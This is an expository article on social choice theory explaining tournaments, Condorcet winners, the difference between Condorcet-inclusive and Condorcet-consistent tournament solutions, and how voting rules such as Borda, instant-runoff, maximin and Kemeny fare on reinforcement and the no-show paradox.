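# Condorcet consistency in tournament solutions: which rules elect the Condorcet winner, and when a single alternative is chosen

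## What is a tournament, and what is a Condorcet winner?

In social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions, a Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other alternative in a one-on-one majority vote. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who analysed such votes in 1785, though the Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull had studied pairwise majorities in the thirteenth century. A Condorcet winner seems the obvious choice for a group that decides by majority, but some groups do not have one. Tournament solutions are rules that pick the best alternatives from the results of all the pairwise votes, whether or not a Condorcet winner exists. A tournament solution is Condorcet consistent if it picks only the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

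### From rankings to a tournament

Suppose five voters must choose among three alternatives, x, y and z, and each ranks all three without ties. Two voters rank them x, y, z from best to worst. Two rank them z, y, x. The fifth ranks them y, x, z.

Under the majority relation, x beats y, written x ≻ y, when more voters rank x above y than rank y above x. In the example, the last three voters prefer y to x, so y beats x by three votes to two. The first two voters and the fifth rank both x and y above z, so x and y each beat z, also by three to two. Thus y wins both of its comparisons, although only one of the five voters ranks it first.

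With strict rankings and an odd number of voters, every majority comparison between two alternatives has a winner. An even number of voters allows ties, which need separate treatment. A tournament keeps only the results of these comparisons, not the ballots. Formally, it is a finite set of alternatives with a relation ≻ such that, for every two alternatives, exactly one beats the other. It is usually drawn with a point for each alternative and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison.

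A tournament records which alternative wins each pairwise comparison, but not by how much. If all five voters had the ranking y, x, z, every comparison would end five to nil instead of three to two, but the tournament would be the same. A rule that uses only the tournament therefore treats a landslide and a one-vote majority identically.

The dominion of an alternative x, written D(x), is the set of alternatives that x beats, and its dominators are the alternatives that beat x. Every alternative other than x belongs to exactly one of these sets, so in a tournament with m alternatives their sizes add up to m − 1. A Condorcet winner is an alternative whose dominion contains all the others, and a Condorcet loser is one whose dominators include all the others. In the example, y is the Condorcet winner and z is the Condorcet loser.

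The definition doesn't require voters, so a round-robin sports competition, in which every two teams meet, also produces a tournament. A Condorcet winner is then a team that won all its matches. Nikolow, Faliszewski and Szufa (2026), in *Maps of Tournaments*, built one tournament from each of twenty regular seasons of the NBA, the American basketball league. Because two NBA teams meet between two and four times a season, they drew the arrow from the team that scored more total points against the other. They broke ties by the best single game, then by personal fouls, and in a few cases by chance. Moulin (1986), in *Choosing from a tournament*, pointed out that the problem of picking winners also arises outside sport, and cited work in psychology and biology that uses paired comparisons.

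### At most one Condorcet winner, and sometimes none

A tournament has at most one Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner beats every other alternative, so if x and y were both Condorcet winners, each would beat the other. This is impossible because exactly one of any two alternatives beats the other. The same argument shows that there is at most one Condorcet loser.

There may be no Condorcet winner at all. The smallest case needs three voters and three alternatives:

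| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | z |
| 2 | y | z | x |
| 3 | z | x | y |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer x to y, voters 1 and 2 prefer y to z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer z to x. So x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x. Whichever alternative the group chooses, two of the three voters prefer the same other alternative. Condorcet's paradox is that the majority relation can be cyclic even though every voter's ranking is transitive.

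A tournament with no Condorcet winner always contains a cycle. Every alternative is beaten by some other, so from any starting point we can keep moving to an alternative that beats the current one. Because the set is finite, we must eventually return to an alternative we have already visited, and the steps between the two visits form a cycle. The converse does not hold, because a tournament with at least four alternatives can have both a Condorcet winner and a cycle among the alternatives that lose to it.

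### Every tournament comes from some set of voters

McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that "any preference pattern whatsoever" can result from majority voting by people with strict, transitive preferences. Every tournament, however disordered, is therefore the majority relation of some set of rankings.

The proof is a construction. Take any tournament on m alternatives. For each pair in which a beats b, introduce two voters, and list the remaining alternatives in any order as x₁, x₂, …, xₘ₋₂. The first voter has the ranking

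a, b, x₁, x₂, …, xₘ₋₂

and the second has

xₘ₋₂, …, x₂, x₁, a, b.

The two voters introduced for the pair a, b both prefer a to b and disagree on every other pair. The first ranks a and b above all the other alternatives, the second ranks them below, and the two rank the other alternatives in opposite orders. Their votes therefore cancel on every pair except a, b, where a leads by two votes. When we combine the voters for all pairs, the two introduced for each pair decide that comparison in the required direction.

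There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the construction uses m(m − 1) voters, which is an even number. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein observe in *Tournament Solutions* that one more voter with any ranking can be added to make the electorate odd, as assumed, without changing any majority, since a single vote cannot overturn a lead of two. For the three-cycle, the construction gives six voters, who are Condorcet's three voters each counted twice.

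As that case suggests, McGarvey's method uses more voters than it needs. Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017) trace the later improvements in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*. Richard Stearns showed in 1959 that m + 2 voters are enough, and by 1964 the combined results of Stearns, Paul Erdős and Leo Moser had established that the number required grows in proportion to m/log m. So no committee of fixed size can produce every tournament. Three voters can produce all tournaments on up to seven alternatives but not all of those on eight, which is the starting point for Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan's *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026). Their *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) shows that five voters can produce every tournament on twelve alternatives but not every tournament on 22, which leaves the exact threshold somewhere between those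 sizes.

McGarvey's theorem is the reason we can study tournaments without referring to voters. Whatever holds for all tournaments holds for the majority relation of every odd electorate with strict rankings, because that relation is a tournament. The theorem is needed for counterexamples. If a rule behaves badly on some tournament, the theorem guarantees an electorate on which it behaves badly in the same way. That electorate may have to be large, so a counterexample with many alternatives may never arise in a committee of three or five.

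### Why a solution returns a set

A tournament solution is a function S that assigns to each tournament T a non-empty set S(T) of its alternatives, called the choice set. It must also treat isomorphic tournaments alike. Two tournaments are isomorphic, or have the same shape, if renaming the alternatives can turn the first into the second while keeping every result. The same renaming must then turn the first choice set into the second. This condition rules out favouring an alternative for its name, and it greatly reduces the number of cases. There are 268,435,456 tournaments on eight labelled alternatives, but they have only 6,880 different shapes (Airiau 2009, *Introduction to Tournaments*, lecture slides).

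The function returns a set because a single choice is not always possible. In a three-cycle, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Renaming x as y, y as z and z as x leaves these three results unchanged, so it must also leave the choice set unchanged. The choice set therefore contains the new name of each of its members. Since it is not empty, it must contain x, y and z, so every tournament solution chooses all three.

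No tournament solution can be resolute, that is, always pick exactly one alternative, once there are three alternatives. A group that insists on a single winner has to use something from outside the tournament, such as a lottery, a chairperson's casting vote or an order of play. For example, suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, and the group holds a knockout. If x plays y first, x wins and then loses to z. If y plays z first, y wins and then loses to x. In such a cycle the alternative that enters last always wins, so the schedule determines the winner. Moulin studied choice by fixed knockout trees in general. These trees always produce one winner, but they treat the alternatives unequally.

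The argument extends beyond three alternatives. Brandt (2008), in *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments*, notes that a solution must select every alternative if the tournament is so symmetric that, for any two alternatives, some renaming takes the first to the second and preserves all the results. For example, if five alternatives are arranged in a circle and each beats the next two clockwise, rotating the circle can take any alternative to any other, so all five are in the choice set.

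Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein's definition of a tournament solution requires only non-emptiness and equal treatment, so the rule that always chooses every alternative qualifies. The definition does not require a solution to choose the Condorcet winner when there is one, or to choose it alone.

### A five-alternative example

Most differences between solutions show up only in tournaments that are larger and less symmetric than the three-cycle. The tournament below has five alternatives, a to e. The score column gives the number of alternatives each one beats, which is the size of its dominion.

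| Alternative | Dominion (it beats) | Dominators (they beat it) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c, e | d | 3 |
| b | c, d | a, e | 2 |
| c | d, e | a, b | 2 |
| d | a, e | b, c | 2 |
| e | b | a, c, d | 1 |

The scores are 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, which add up to ten, the number of pairs. Airiau's slides use the same tournament with c and d swapped. There is no Condorcet winner, since even a loses to d, and no Condorcet loser, since even e beats b. Four triples form cycles: a, b, d; a, c, d; b, c, e; and b, d, e.

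The only renaming of the alternatives that keeps all the results is the one that changes nothing. Such a renaming must also keep the scores, so it leaves a and e in place and can only rearrange b, c and d. Among those three, b beats the other two and c beats d, so they cannot change places either. Equal treatment therefore does not force any alternative into the choice set, and two reasonable rules can disagree about this tournament.

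McGarvey's construction would need twenty voters to produce it. Three are enough:

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e |
| 2 | c, e, b, d, a |
| 3 | d, a, e, b, c |

Every comparison is decided two to one. For example, voters 1 and 3 rank a above b, while voters 2 and 3 rank d above a. Alternative a would be the Condorcet winner if it did not lose to d.

The changed version of the example reverses this one result, so that a beats d, and keeps the other nine. The dominion of a is then b, c, d and e, and a has no dominators, so a is the Condorcet winner. The dominion of d shrinks to e, and its dominators are now a, b and c. The scores become 4 for a, 2 for b and c, and 1 for d and e.

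A small change to one ballot is enough to bring this about. If voter 2, who ranks a last, swaps the last two places on the ballot, a moves up to fourth and the two cycles that ran through it disappear. The other two cycles remain, so b still beats c, c still beats e and e still beats b, but a beats all three.

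## What is the difference between including the Condorcet winner and electing it alone?

The definition of a tournament solution does not require a rule to choose the Condorcet winner, so this must be added as a separate condition, which has a weak and a strong version.

A tournament solution S is Condorcet-inclusive if x ∈ S(T) for every tournament T that has a Condorcet winner x. It is Condorcet-consistent if S(T) = {x} for every such tournament.

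A Condorcet-consistent rule elects the Condorcet winner x alone, so it also satisfies inclusion. A rule that satisfies only inclusion may choose other alternatives along with x, and a group that needs one decision may then end up with an alternative that a majority likes less than x.

A resolute rule always returns a single alternative, so if it includes the Condorcet winner, it elects it alone. *Regret-free truth-telling voting rules* (2022) considers only resolute rules, so it can define Condorcet consistency simply as choosing the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Tournament solutions cannot be resolute, so a definition for them has to specify whether the Condorcet winner must be chosen alone.

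### Which requirement belongs in the definition?

Authors differ on whether electing the Condorcet winner alone is part of the definition of a tournament solution or a separate axiom. Moulin's definition of a choice correspondence, his term for such a rule, requires only that it never return the empty set. He then makes electing the Condorcet winner alone his first axiom, which he calls Condorcet consistency. Jean-François Laslier's 1997 book *Tournament Solutions and Majority Voting* includes this requirement in the definition, so a rule that violates it is not a tournament solution. Airiau also includes it in the definition, alongside non-emptiness and equal treatment.

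Brandt's definition requires S(T) to contain the Condorcet winner but allows other alternatives, and a footnote describes Laslier's definition as "slightly more stringent". Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein do not require S(T) even to contain the Condorcet winner, and they mention Laslier for contrast.

What is true of every tournament solution therefore depends on the definition used. Under Laslier's definition, every tournament solution picks a single alternative from a pair, but under Brandt's, some do not. Brandt's definition does require every tournament solution to include the Condorcet winner. The definition of Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein does not, because it admits the rule that always picks the alternatives with the lowest score. In the changed version of the five-alternative example, that rule picks d and e and leaves out the Condorcet winner, a.

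The property of electing the Condorcet winner alone also goes by several names. Dutta and Laslier, in *Comparison functions and choice correspondences*, call it "Strong Condorcet" and list it as a separate condition, although Laslier's book makes it part of the definition of a tournament solution. *Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules and the Strict Condorcet Choice Function* (2025) calls it "the strict Condorcet-winner property". *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (2020) uses the more common name, Condorcet-consistency, for the property, which all the solutions it studies satisfy.

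### Two rules that include the winner without electing it alone

The simplest rule that always includes the Condorcet winner selects every alternative. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein call it TRIV, for trivial. With two or more alternatives, it never elects the Condorcet winner alone.

TRIV is useless for making decisions, but it satisfies some standard axioms. It is monotonic, so a chosen alternative stays in the choice set if it comes to beat more rivals. It is also stable, so it picks a set from both B and C exactly when it picks that set from their union. Brandt, Seedig and colleagues (2020), in *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions*, use TRIV to show that such axioms do not capture how sharply a rule discriminates. The axioms do not imply Condorcet consistency either, since TRIV satisfies them but is not Condorcet-consistent.

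The next rule, CNL (Condorcet non-losers), picks every alternative except a Condorcet loser when there are two or more. In other words, it picks every alternative that beats at least one other. A Condorcet winner beats all the others, so CNL is inclusive. From a pair, it picks only the winner. But if x beats y and z, and y beats z, CNL picks both x and y, although x is the Condorcet winner.

In the changed example, every alternative beats at least one other, so CNL returns all five, as TRIV does. Both rules include a, but neither distinguishes it from d.

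If a tournament is an ordering, repeating CNL removes the bottom alternative each time until only the top one is left. In the changed example, repeating CNL removes nothing, because the cycles among b, c, d and e give each of them a win.

CNL is still useful because Brandt starts from it to build a sharper rule. A definition that required the Condorcet winner to be chosen alone would exclude it. Given a rule S, call a set X S-stable if S picks all of X when choosing from X, and never picks an outside alternative y when y is added to X. The new rule picks the smallest S-stable set, when exactly one is smallest.

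Take S to be CNL in the changed example. The set {a} is S-stable, since CNL picks only a from each of the pairs {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d} and {a, e}. It is also the only smallest S-stable set, because any other set containing a has {a} inside it, and any set without a fails to be S-stable, since CNL would pick a if it were added. So the new rule elects a alone. The same argument works for any Condorcet winner and any inclusive rule that picks only the winner from each pair. Starting from CNL, the construction produces the top cycle, one of the classical tournament solutions.

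### Refinements, coarsenings and the largest consistent rule

We can often infer how one solution behaves from how another does. Let S′ be a refinement of S, meaning that S′(T) ⊆ S(T) for every tournament T.

If a tournament solution S is Condorcet-consistent, then so is any solution S′ that always chooses a subset of S's choices. When a tournament T has a Condorcet winner x, S(T) = {x}, so S′(T) is a subset of {x}. Since S′(T) is not empty, it is {x}.

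Inclusion passes the other way, from S′ to its coarsening S. If x is in S′(T), it is also in the larger set S(T).

A coarsening of a consistent solution need not be consistent. TRIV, for example, is a coarsening of every solution, including the consistent ones, but is not itself consistent. Similarly, a refinement of an inclusive solution need not be inclusive. The rule that always picks the lowest scorers is a refinement of TRIV, which is inclusive, but it leaves out a in the changed example.

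The largest Condorcet-consistent solution selects the Condorcet winner alone if there is one, and every alternative otherwise. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) lists it as "the Condorcet rule"; we write it as COND. A solution S is Condorcet-consistent exactly when it refines COND. If S is consistent, it agrees with COND whenever there is a Condorcet winner, and otherwise COND selects every alternative, so S(T) ⊆ COND(T) in both cases. Conversely, COND is consistent, so any refinement of it is too, by the inheritance rule just proved.

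There is no smallest rule among those that elect the Condorcet winner alone whenever one exists. When there is no Condorcet winner, one such rule could pick the highest scorers and another the lowest scorers. In the original five-alternative example, the first rule picks a and the second picks e, so a common refinement would have to return the empty set.

Similarly, a solution is Condorcet-inclusive exactly when it has a Condorcet-consistent refinement. If it has one, it includes everything the refinement selects, and therefore the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Conversely, any inclusive solution S can be made consistent by returning only the Condorcet winner when there is one and leaving S unchanged otherwise. The new rule refines S because S already included the winner. Applying this change to TRIV gives COND. The new rule may, however, lose other attractive properties of S.

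### Both properties from choices between two alternatives

So far we have assumed the two properties, but they also follow from more basic requirements on how a rule chooses from pairs and how its choices from small sets constrain its choices from larger ones. S(B) denotes what S chooses from the alternatives in B alone, with the results among them unchanged.

Majority rule on pairs means that S({x, y}) = {x} whenever x beats y. This is a real restriction, since TRIV picks both.

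The expansion condition γ, which the economist Amartya Sen formulated in 1971 and Moulin calls Expansion, concerns single alternatives:

if x ∈ S(B) and x ∈ S(C), then x ∈ S(B ∪ C).

If a rule S follows majority rule on pairs and satisfies γ, it includes the Condorcet winner. Suppose x beats all the other alternatives, y₁, y₂, …, yₖ. Majority rule puts x in S({x, y₁}) and in S({x, y₂}), so γ puts x in S({x, y₁, y₂}). Repeating this step with {x, y₃}, and so on up to {x, yₖ}, shows that S chooses x from the full set. The proof uses only that x is among the alternatives picked from each pair, so a rule that satisfies γ and picks both members of every pair also includes the Condorcet winner.

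A rule can follow majority rule on pairs and satisfy γ without being Condorcet-consistent. CNL is one example. It satisfies γ because an alternative that beats something in B still beats it in B ∪ C. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, give an even smaller example with only three alternatives, a, b and c. Their function picks a from {a, b}, a from {a, c} and b from {b, c}, but all three from {a, b, c}. It satisfies γ because γ can require a function to include alternatives but never to exclude them. To elect the Condorcet winner alone, we need a condition that also excludes alternatives.

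Brandt and Harrenstein's version γ̂, read "gamma-hat", concerns the whole choice set instead of its members:

if S(B) = S(C), then S(B ∪ C) = S(B).

The same induction gives consistency. Majority rule on pairs gives S({x, y₁}) = {x} and S({x, y₂}) = {x}. These choice sets are equal, so γ̂ gives S({x, y₁, y₂}) = {x}. We then combine this set with {x, y₃} and continue until S returns {x} from the whole tournament. In the changed example, three applications of γ̂ take us from the four pairs containing a to S({a, b, c, d, e}) = {a}.

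Conversely, every Condorcet-consistent solution follows majority rule on pairs, because a pair always has a Condorcet winner. Condorcet consistency and majority rule on pairs are therefore equivalent for solutions that satisfy γ̂.

Brandt and Harrenstein connect this to an older requirement, the generalized Condorcet condition, under which S must pick only x from the whole set if it picks only x from every pair {x, y}. This condition doesn't involve majorities, so it applies to any choice function, including a single person's. It follows from γ̂ alone, by the induction above. TRIV meets it vacuously, because TRIV never picks a single alternative from a pair. The condition becomes Condorcet consistency only when majority rule decides the pairs.

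Without majority rule on pairs, γ̂ doesn't guarantee that the Condorcet winner is included. The reverse of COND, which picks the Condorcet loser alone if there is one and all alternatives otherwise, satisfies γ̂ but can exclude the Condorcet winner. The four rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Majority rule on pairs | γ | γ̂ | Inclusive | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIV | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
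| CNL | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| COND | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| COND upside down | no | yes | yes | no | no |

To prove that COND satisfies γ, suppose it picks x from both B and C but not from B ∪ C. Then B ∪ C has a Condorcet winner y other than x. If y belongs to B, it is the Condorcet winner there too, so COND picks only y from B, a contradiction. The same argument applies if y belongs to C. For γ̂, suppose COND returns the same set from B and C. If the set is a single alternative, that alternative beats everything else in both B and C, and so in their union. If the set has several members, COND has returned all of B and all of C, so B = C. Swapping winners and losers proves the entries in the last row. CNL fails γ̂ on an ordering of three alternatives, where it picks only x from {x, y} and from {x, z}, but x and y from all three.

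Sen also studied a contraction condition, α, which runs in the other direction: an alternative that S picks from B ∪ C must also be picked from whichever of B and C contain it. He proved that α and γ together hold exactly when a choice function is rationalizable, meaning that there is one fixed preference relation for which S always returns the alternatives to which nothing else available is preferred. Brandt and Harrenstein show that every rationalizable choice function satisfies γ̂. Rationalizable rules that use majority rule on pairs might therefore seem an easy source of Condorcet consistency.

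No Condorcet-consistent solution satisfies α once there are three alternatives. Moulin proves this with the three-cycle, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. If a Condorcet-consistent solution S picked x from the cycle, α would require S to pick x from {x, z}, but S must pick only z there because z beats x. The same argument excludes y, which loses to x, and z, which loses to y, so S has nothing left to pick. A solution that only has to include the Condorcet winner can satisfy α, as TRIV does.

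### How little consistency demands

All Condorcet-consistent solutions agree on tournaments with up to three alternatives. With two alternatives, there is always a Condorcet winner. With three, there is either a Condorcet winner or a cycle, and every solution picks all three alternatives from a cycle.

Condorcet-consistent rules can already differ widely with four alternatives. There are four shapes of tournament on four alternatives. Two of them have a Condorcet winner, with the other three alternatives forming either an ordering or a cycle. In the third shape, three alternatives form a cycle and all beat the fourth, so a rule that treats alternatives equally can choose the cycle, the fourth alternative, or all four. The last shape has scores 2, 2, 1 and 1 and no symmetry, so such a rule can choose any of its 15 non-empty subsets. That makes 3 × 15 = 45 Condorcet-consistent ways of choosing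 from four alternatives. With five alternatives there are twelve shapes, and only four of them have a Condorcet winner.

Some of these consistent rules are absurd. One elects the Condorcet winner alone if there is one and otherwise picks the alternatives with the lowest score. It is Condorcet-consistent by construction, and it treats tournaments of the same shape alike because scores don't depend on names. Yet it elects a in the changed example and e in the original, although the one result that differs doesn't involve e.

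If we remove b, the remaining alternatives are a, c, d and e. The first three form a cycle and each of them beats e, but the rule elects e alone, so a Condorcet-consistent solution can elect a Condorcet loser. *Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules and the Strict Condorcet Choice Function* treats the ban on such choices as a separate "Anti-Condorcet-loser property". Neither requirement implies the other, since CNL never elects a Condorcet loser from two or more alternatives but is not Condorcet-consistent, while the lowest-scorer rule is Condorcet-consistent but can elect a Condorcet loser.

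The lowest-scorer rule is not monotonic either. If we change the original example so that e also beats d, e's score rises to 2 and d's falls to 1. The rule then picks d instead of e, even though e's results only improved.

It also violates γ. The rule picks all three alternatives from the cycle a, b, d and all three from the cycle a, c, d. But from a, b, c and d together it picks only c and d, which have one win each, and drops a, which has two. It violates γ̂ too. Suppose q, r and s form a cycle, all three beat both x and p, and x beats p. The rule picks only x from {x, p}, where x is the Condorcet winner, and only x from {x, q, r, s}, where x has no wins. But it picks only p from all five. So majority rule on pairs together with γ̂ is sufficient for consistency but not necessary.

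A natural repair is to extend the requirement from a single winner to a winning group. Moulin uses an axiom that J. H. Smith introduced in 1973, which requires the choice set to lie within a set B whenever every alternative in B beats every alternative outside it. When B contains one alternative, this is Condorcet consistency. Smith's axiom forbids choosing e from a, c, d and e, because a, c and d form a cycle and each beats e. But it still allows e in the full five-alternative example, where a beats c, c beats e, e beats b, b beats d and d beats a. This cycle runs through all five alternatives, so it must enter any smaller group from outside, which means that some outsider beats a member of the group.

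## Which common voting rules elect the Condorcet winner, and what do such rules give up?

Plurality, Borda's rule, instant-runoff voting and most other rules that people use or propose depend on the ballots, or at least on the size of each majority, and a tournament records neither. Condorcet consistency means the same for these rules as for tournament solutions.

### Scoring rules and instant-runoff voting

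A scoring rule awards points for each place on a ballot and elects the alternative with the highest total. With three alternatives, we can scale the points so that first place earns 1, second place s and last place 0, where s lies between 0 and 1. Plurality voting, which counts only first places, has s = 0. Borda's rule, usually stated with 2, 1 and 0 points, has s = ½. Jean-Charles de Borda presented it to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770.

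Peter Fishburn published this example with seven voters in 1984:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a, b, c |
| 2 | b, c, a |
| 1 | b, a, c |
| 1 | c, a, b |

Four of the seven voters prefer a to b and four prefer a to c, so a is the Condorcet winner. If a first place earns 1 point, a second place s and a third place 0, then a gets 3 + 2s points, b gets 3 + 3s and c gets 1 + 2s, so b beats a for every s above 0. With Borda's usual points of 2, 1 and 0, the totals are 8 for a, 9 for b and 4 for c. Under plurality, a and b tie with three votes each, so a is still not the sole winner.

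b leads because six of the seven voters rank it above c, while only four rank a above c. This gains b more points on a than it loses by trailing a head to head.

No scoring rule always elects the Condorcet winner alone, whatever points it assigns. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, give an example by Florian Grundbacher with five voters. Two rank the alternatives a, b, c, and one each ranks them b, a, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. The Condorcet winner is a, which beats each rival by three votes to two. But a and b each have two first places, two second places and one last place, so every scoring rule gives them the same total.

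Instant-runoff voting repeatedly removes the alternative with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to the next remaining alternative on each, until one alternative has a majority. In Fishburn's example it removes c, whose single ballot goes to a, and a wins by four votes to three. But it fails to elect the Condorcet winner for the five voters of the opening example, relabeled here with a, b and c. Two rank them a, b, c, two rank them c, b, a, and one ranks them b, a, c. Instant-runoff voting removes the Condorcet winner, b, in the first round because b has only one first place, and then elects a. Plurality also rejects b, which gets one vote, and leaves a tied for first with the Condorcet loser, c, at two votes each.

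Borda's rule elects the Condorcet winner b in this example, with 6 points for b, 5 for a and 4 for c. In general b scores 1 + 4s, a scores 2 + s and c scores 2, so b wins whenever s is above ⅓. Raising s helps compromise candidates such as b, but in Fishburn's example every rule with s above 0 fails to elect the Condorcet winner.

### Rules based on majority margins

The margin of x over y, written m(x, y), is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. In Fishburn's example m(a, b) = 1, m(a, c) = 1 and m(b, c) = 5. A Condorcet winner has a positive margin over every rival.

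Maximin elects the alternative whose worst margin is highest. It is Condorcet-consistent because a Condorcet winner x has a positive worst margin, while every other alternative loses to x and so has a negative one. In Fishburn's example the worst margins are 1 for a, −1 for b and −5 for c.

Edward Nanson's rule, from 1883, uses Borda scores and still elects the Condorcet winner. Here the Borda score of x is the sum of its margins over all the others, which orders the alternatives just as the usual points do. Nanson's rule deletes every alternative whose score is not positive, recalculates the scores among the rest, and repeats until no alternative has a positive score. The scores always add up to zero, because each margin counts once for the winner and once against the loser. A Condorcet winner x has a positive score as long as any rival remains, so the rule never deletes x. Some rival must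 then have a negative score, so every round deletes at least one, until only x is left. In Fishburn's example the scores are 4 for b, 2 for a and −6 for c. The rule deletes c, and a then beats b by one vote.

Kemeny's rule considers every possible ranking of the alternatives and counts, pair by pair, how many voters agree with it. The alternative at the top of the ranking with the most agreement wins. If a ranking puts the Condorcet winner x below some other alternatives, moving x to the top changes only x's pairs with those alternatives, and a majority agrees with each change. The total agreement therefore rises, so x is at the top of every best ranking.

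Ranked pairs and the Schulze method also elect the Condorcet winner, because no alternative beats it. Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the majority victories from the largest margin to the smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. No cycle can include the Condorcet winner, so the rule keeps all of that alternative's victories. The Schulze method, or beat path, compares chains of victories from x to y with chains from y to x and rates each chain by its narrowest victory. The Condorcet winner wins every comparison because it has a chain to each rival and no chain leads back to it.

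Borda's rule depends only on margins, yet it can fail to elect the Condorcet winner. Condorcet consistency guarantees little when there is no Condorcet winner. Maximin, for example, is Condorcet consistent but can elect a Condorcet loser. Suppose x loses to y, z and w by one vote each, while y beats z, z beats w and w beats y by three votes each. The worst margin is −1 for x and −3 for each of the others, so maximin elects x.

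### Merging two electorates

Reinforcement requires that if two districts vote separately and their sets of winners overlap, the same rule applied to all the ballots together elects exactly the alternatives that won in both. If each district elects only a, for example, the combined electorate must also elect only a. Scoring rules satisfy reinforcement because an alternative's total score is the sum of its scores in the two districts. Peyton Young proved in 1975 that they are the only rules that satisfy it while treating voters alike, treating alternatives alike and meeting a continuity condition, under which a large enough group of voters always outweighs a small one.

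Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, proved that reinforcement conflicts with electing the Condorcet winner when there are three or more alternatives. Their theorem counts an alternative as a Condorcet winner even if it ties some comparisons. Electing such a winner satisfies reinforcement on electorates that have one, but the conflict arises as soon as the rule must also choose for even one electorate that has none.

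Keyvan Kardel found a proof for strict Condorcet winners that uses only nine voters. Six of them form a double cycle, with two ballots each of a > b > c, b > c > a, and c > a > b. The rule must elect at least one alternative here, and we can label the alternatives so that a is among the winners. Of the other three voters, two rank a > c > b and one ranks c > a > b. In this group a is the Condorcet winner and wins alone, so reinforcement requires a to win among all nine. But c beats both a and b by five votes to four, so c is the Condorcet winner among all nine.

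For rules that treat voters alike and alternatives alike, Brandt, Dong and Peters need only five voters to show that Condorcet consistency conflicts with reinforcement. Suppose two voters have the rankings a, b, c and b, a, c. If c were among their winners, reinforcement would keep c elected after adding a voter with the ranking c, a, b, but a is the Condorcet winner of those three. So the two voters elect a and b together, by symmetry. Three voters in a cycle elect all three alternatives, also by symmetry. Reinforcement then requires the merged group to elect both a and b, but this is Grundbacher's electorate, in which a is the Condorcet winner. Without the symmetry assumptions, the smallest number of voters that produces a conflict is eight. Brandt, Dong and Peters established this with a SAT solver, a program that searches for contradictions in large sets of logical conditions, and for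 seven voters or fewer they built a version of maximin that satisfies reinforcement.

Young and Levenglick also showed that the conflict disappears if the outcome is a ranking of the alternatives instead of a set of winners. Two groups then agree only if they share a whole ranking, so reinforcement applies less often. In the nine-voter example, Kemeny's rule gives the first group the rankings abc, bca and cab, and the second group acb. The groups share no ranking, so reinforcement doesn't apply, even though a comes first in one ranking from each group. Kemeny's rule satisfies this form of reinforcement because the agreement totals of two groups add up, just as points do. Young and Levenglick proved that it is the only rule that satisfies it while treating alternatives alike and following the majority on neighbouring pairs in the ranking.

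Giving up Condorcet consistency doesn't guarantee reinforcement, since instant-runoff voting has neither property. According to *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025), when two groups elect the same candidate under that rule but their union elects another, the two groups have eliminated candidates in different orders.

### Voters who do better by staying at home

Participation requires that no voter gets a worse result by voting than by abstaining. Scoring rules with a fixed tie-breaking order satisfy it because a new ballot gives the current winner at least as many points as any alternative the voter ranks lower, so none of those alternatives can overtake the winner. Fishburn and Steven Brams showed that the single transferable vote, whose one-winner form is instant-runoff voting, violates participation, and they called this the no-show paradox.

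Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet-consistent rule with a single winner suffers from the no-show paradox when there are at least four alternatives and at least 25 voters. Kardel later lowered the voter threshold to 21. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, lowered it to 12 and proved that this is the minimum.

Their argument works on the following ten voters:

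| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | a, b, d, c |
| 3 | b, d, c, a |
| 3 | c, a, b, d |
| 2 | d, c, a, b |

Suppose a Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies participation and elects a or b here. (If it elects c or d, swap a with d and b with c. The swap leaves this electorate as it was, and the same argument applies.)

1. Two voters with the ranking a, b, c, d join. One of their top two alternatives was winning, so the winner must still be a or b.
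2. Suppose it is a. Two voters with the ranking b, d, c, a leave. They rank a last, so a must still win, or they would have gained by leaving. One voter with the ranking a, c, d, b joins, and a must win again. But c now beats each of the others by six votes to five, a contradiction.
3. So the winner after step 1 is b. One voter with the ranking d, c, a, b leaves, and b must still win. Two voters with the ranking c, a, b, d then leave, after which the winner must be b or d.
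4. If it is b, two voters with the ranking b, a, c, d join and b must still win. But a now beats b and c by six to five and d by seven to four.
5. If it is d, one voter with the ranking a, b, c, d leaves, three with the ranking d, c, b, a join, and d must still win. But b is now the Condorcet winner.

The electorate never has more than twelve voters. Any further alternatives can go at the bottom of every ballot, where a rule with these two properties never elects them.

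With four alternatives and at most eleven voters, a suitable rule exists. One such rule is a table of 1,204,215 cases, and it picks a maximin winner in 99.8% of them. But maximin itself already fails with seven voters, and Kemeny's rule with four, no matter how ties are broken.

### Three candidates, and a theorem from 2026

With three alternatives, a Condorcet-consistent rule can avoid the no-show paradox. Moulin showed that maximin satisfies participation when a fixed order breaks ties. Brandt, Dong and Peters proved a converse for rules that allow ties and are homogeneous, meaning that the result stays the same when every ballot is copied. If each voter judges a tied result by the best winner in it, every such Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies participation elects only maximin winners.

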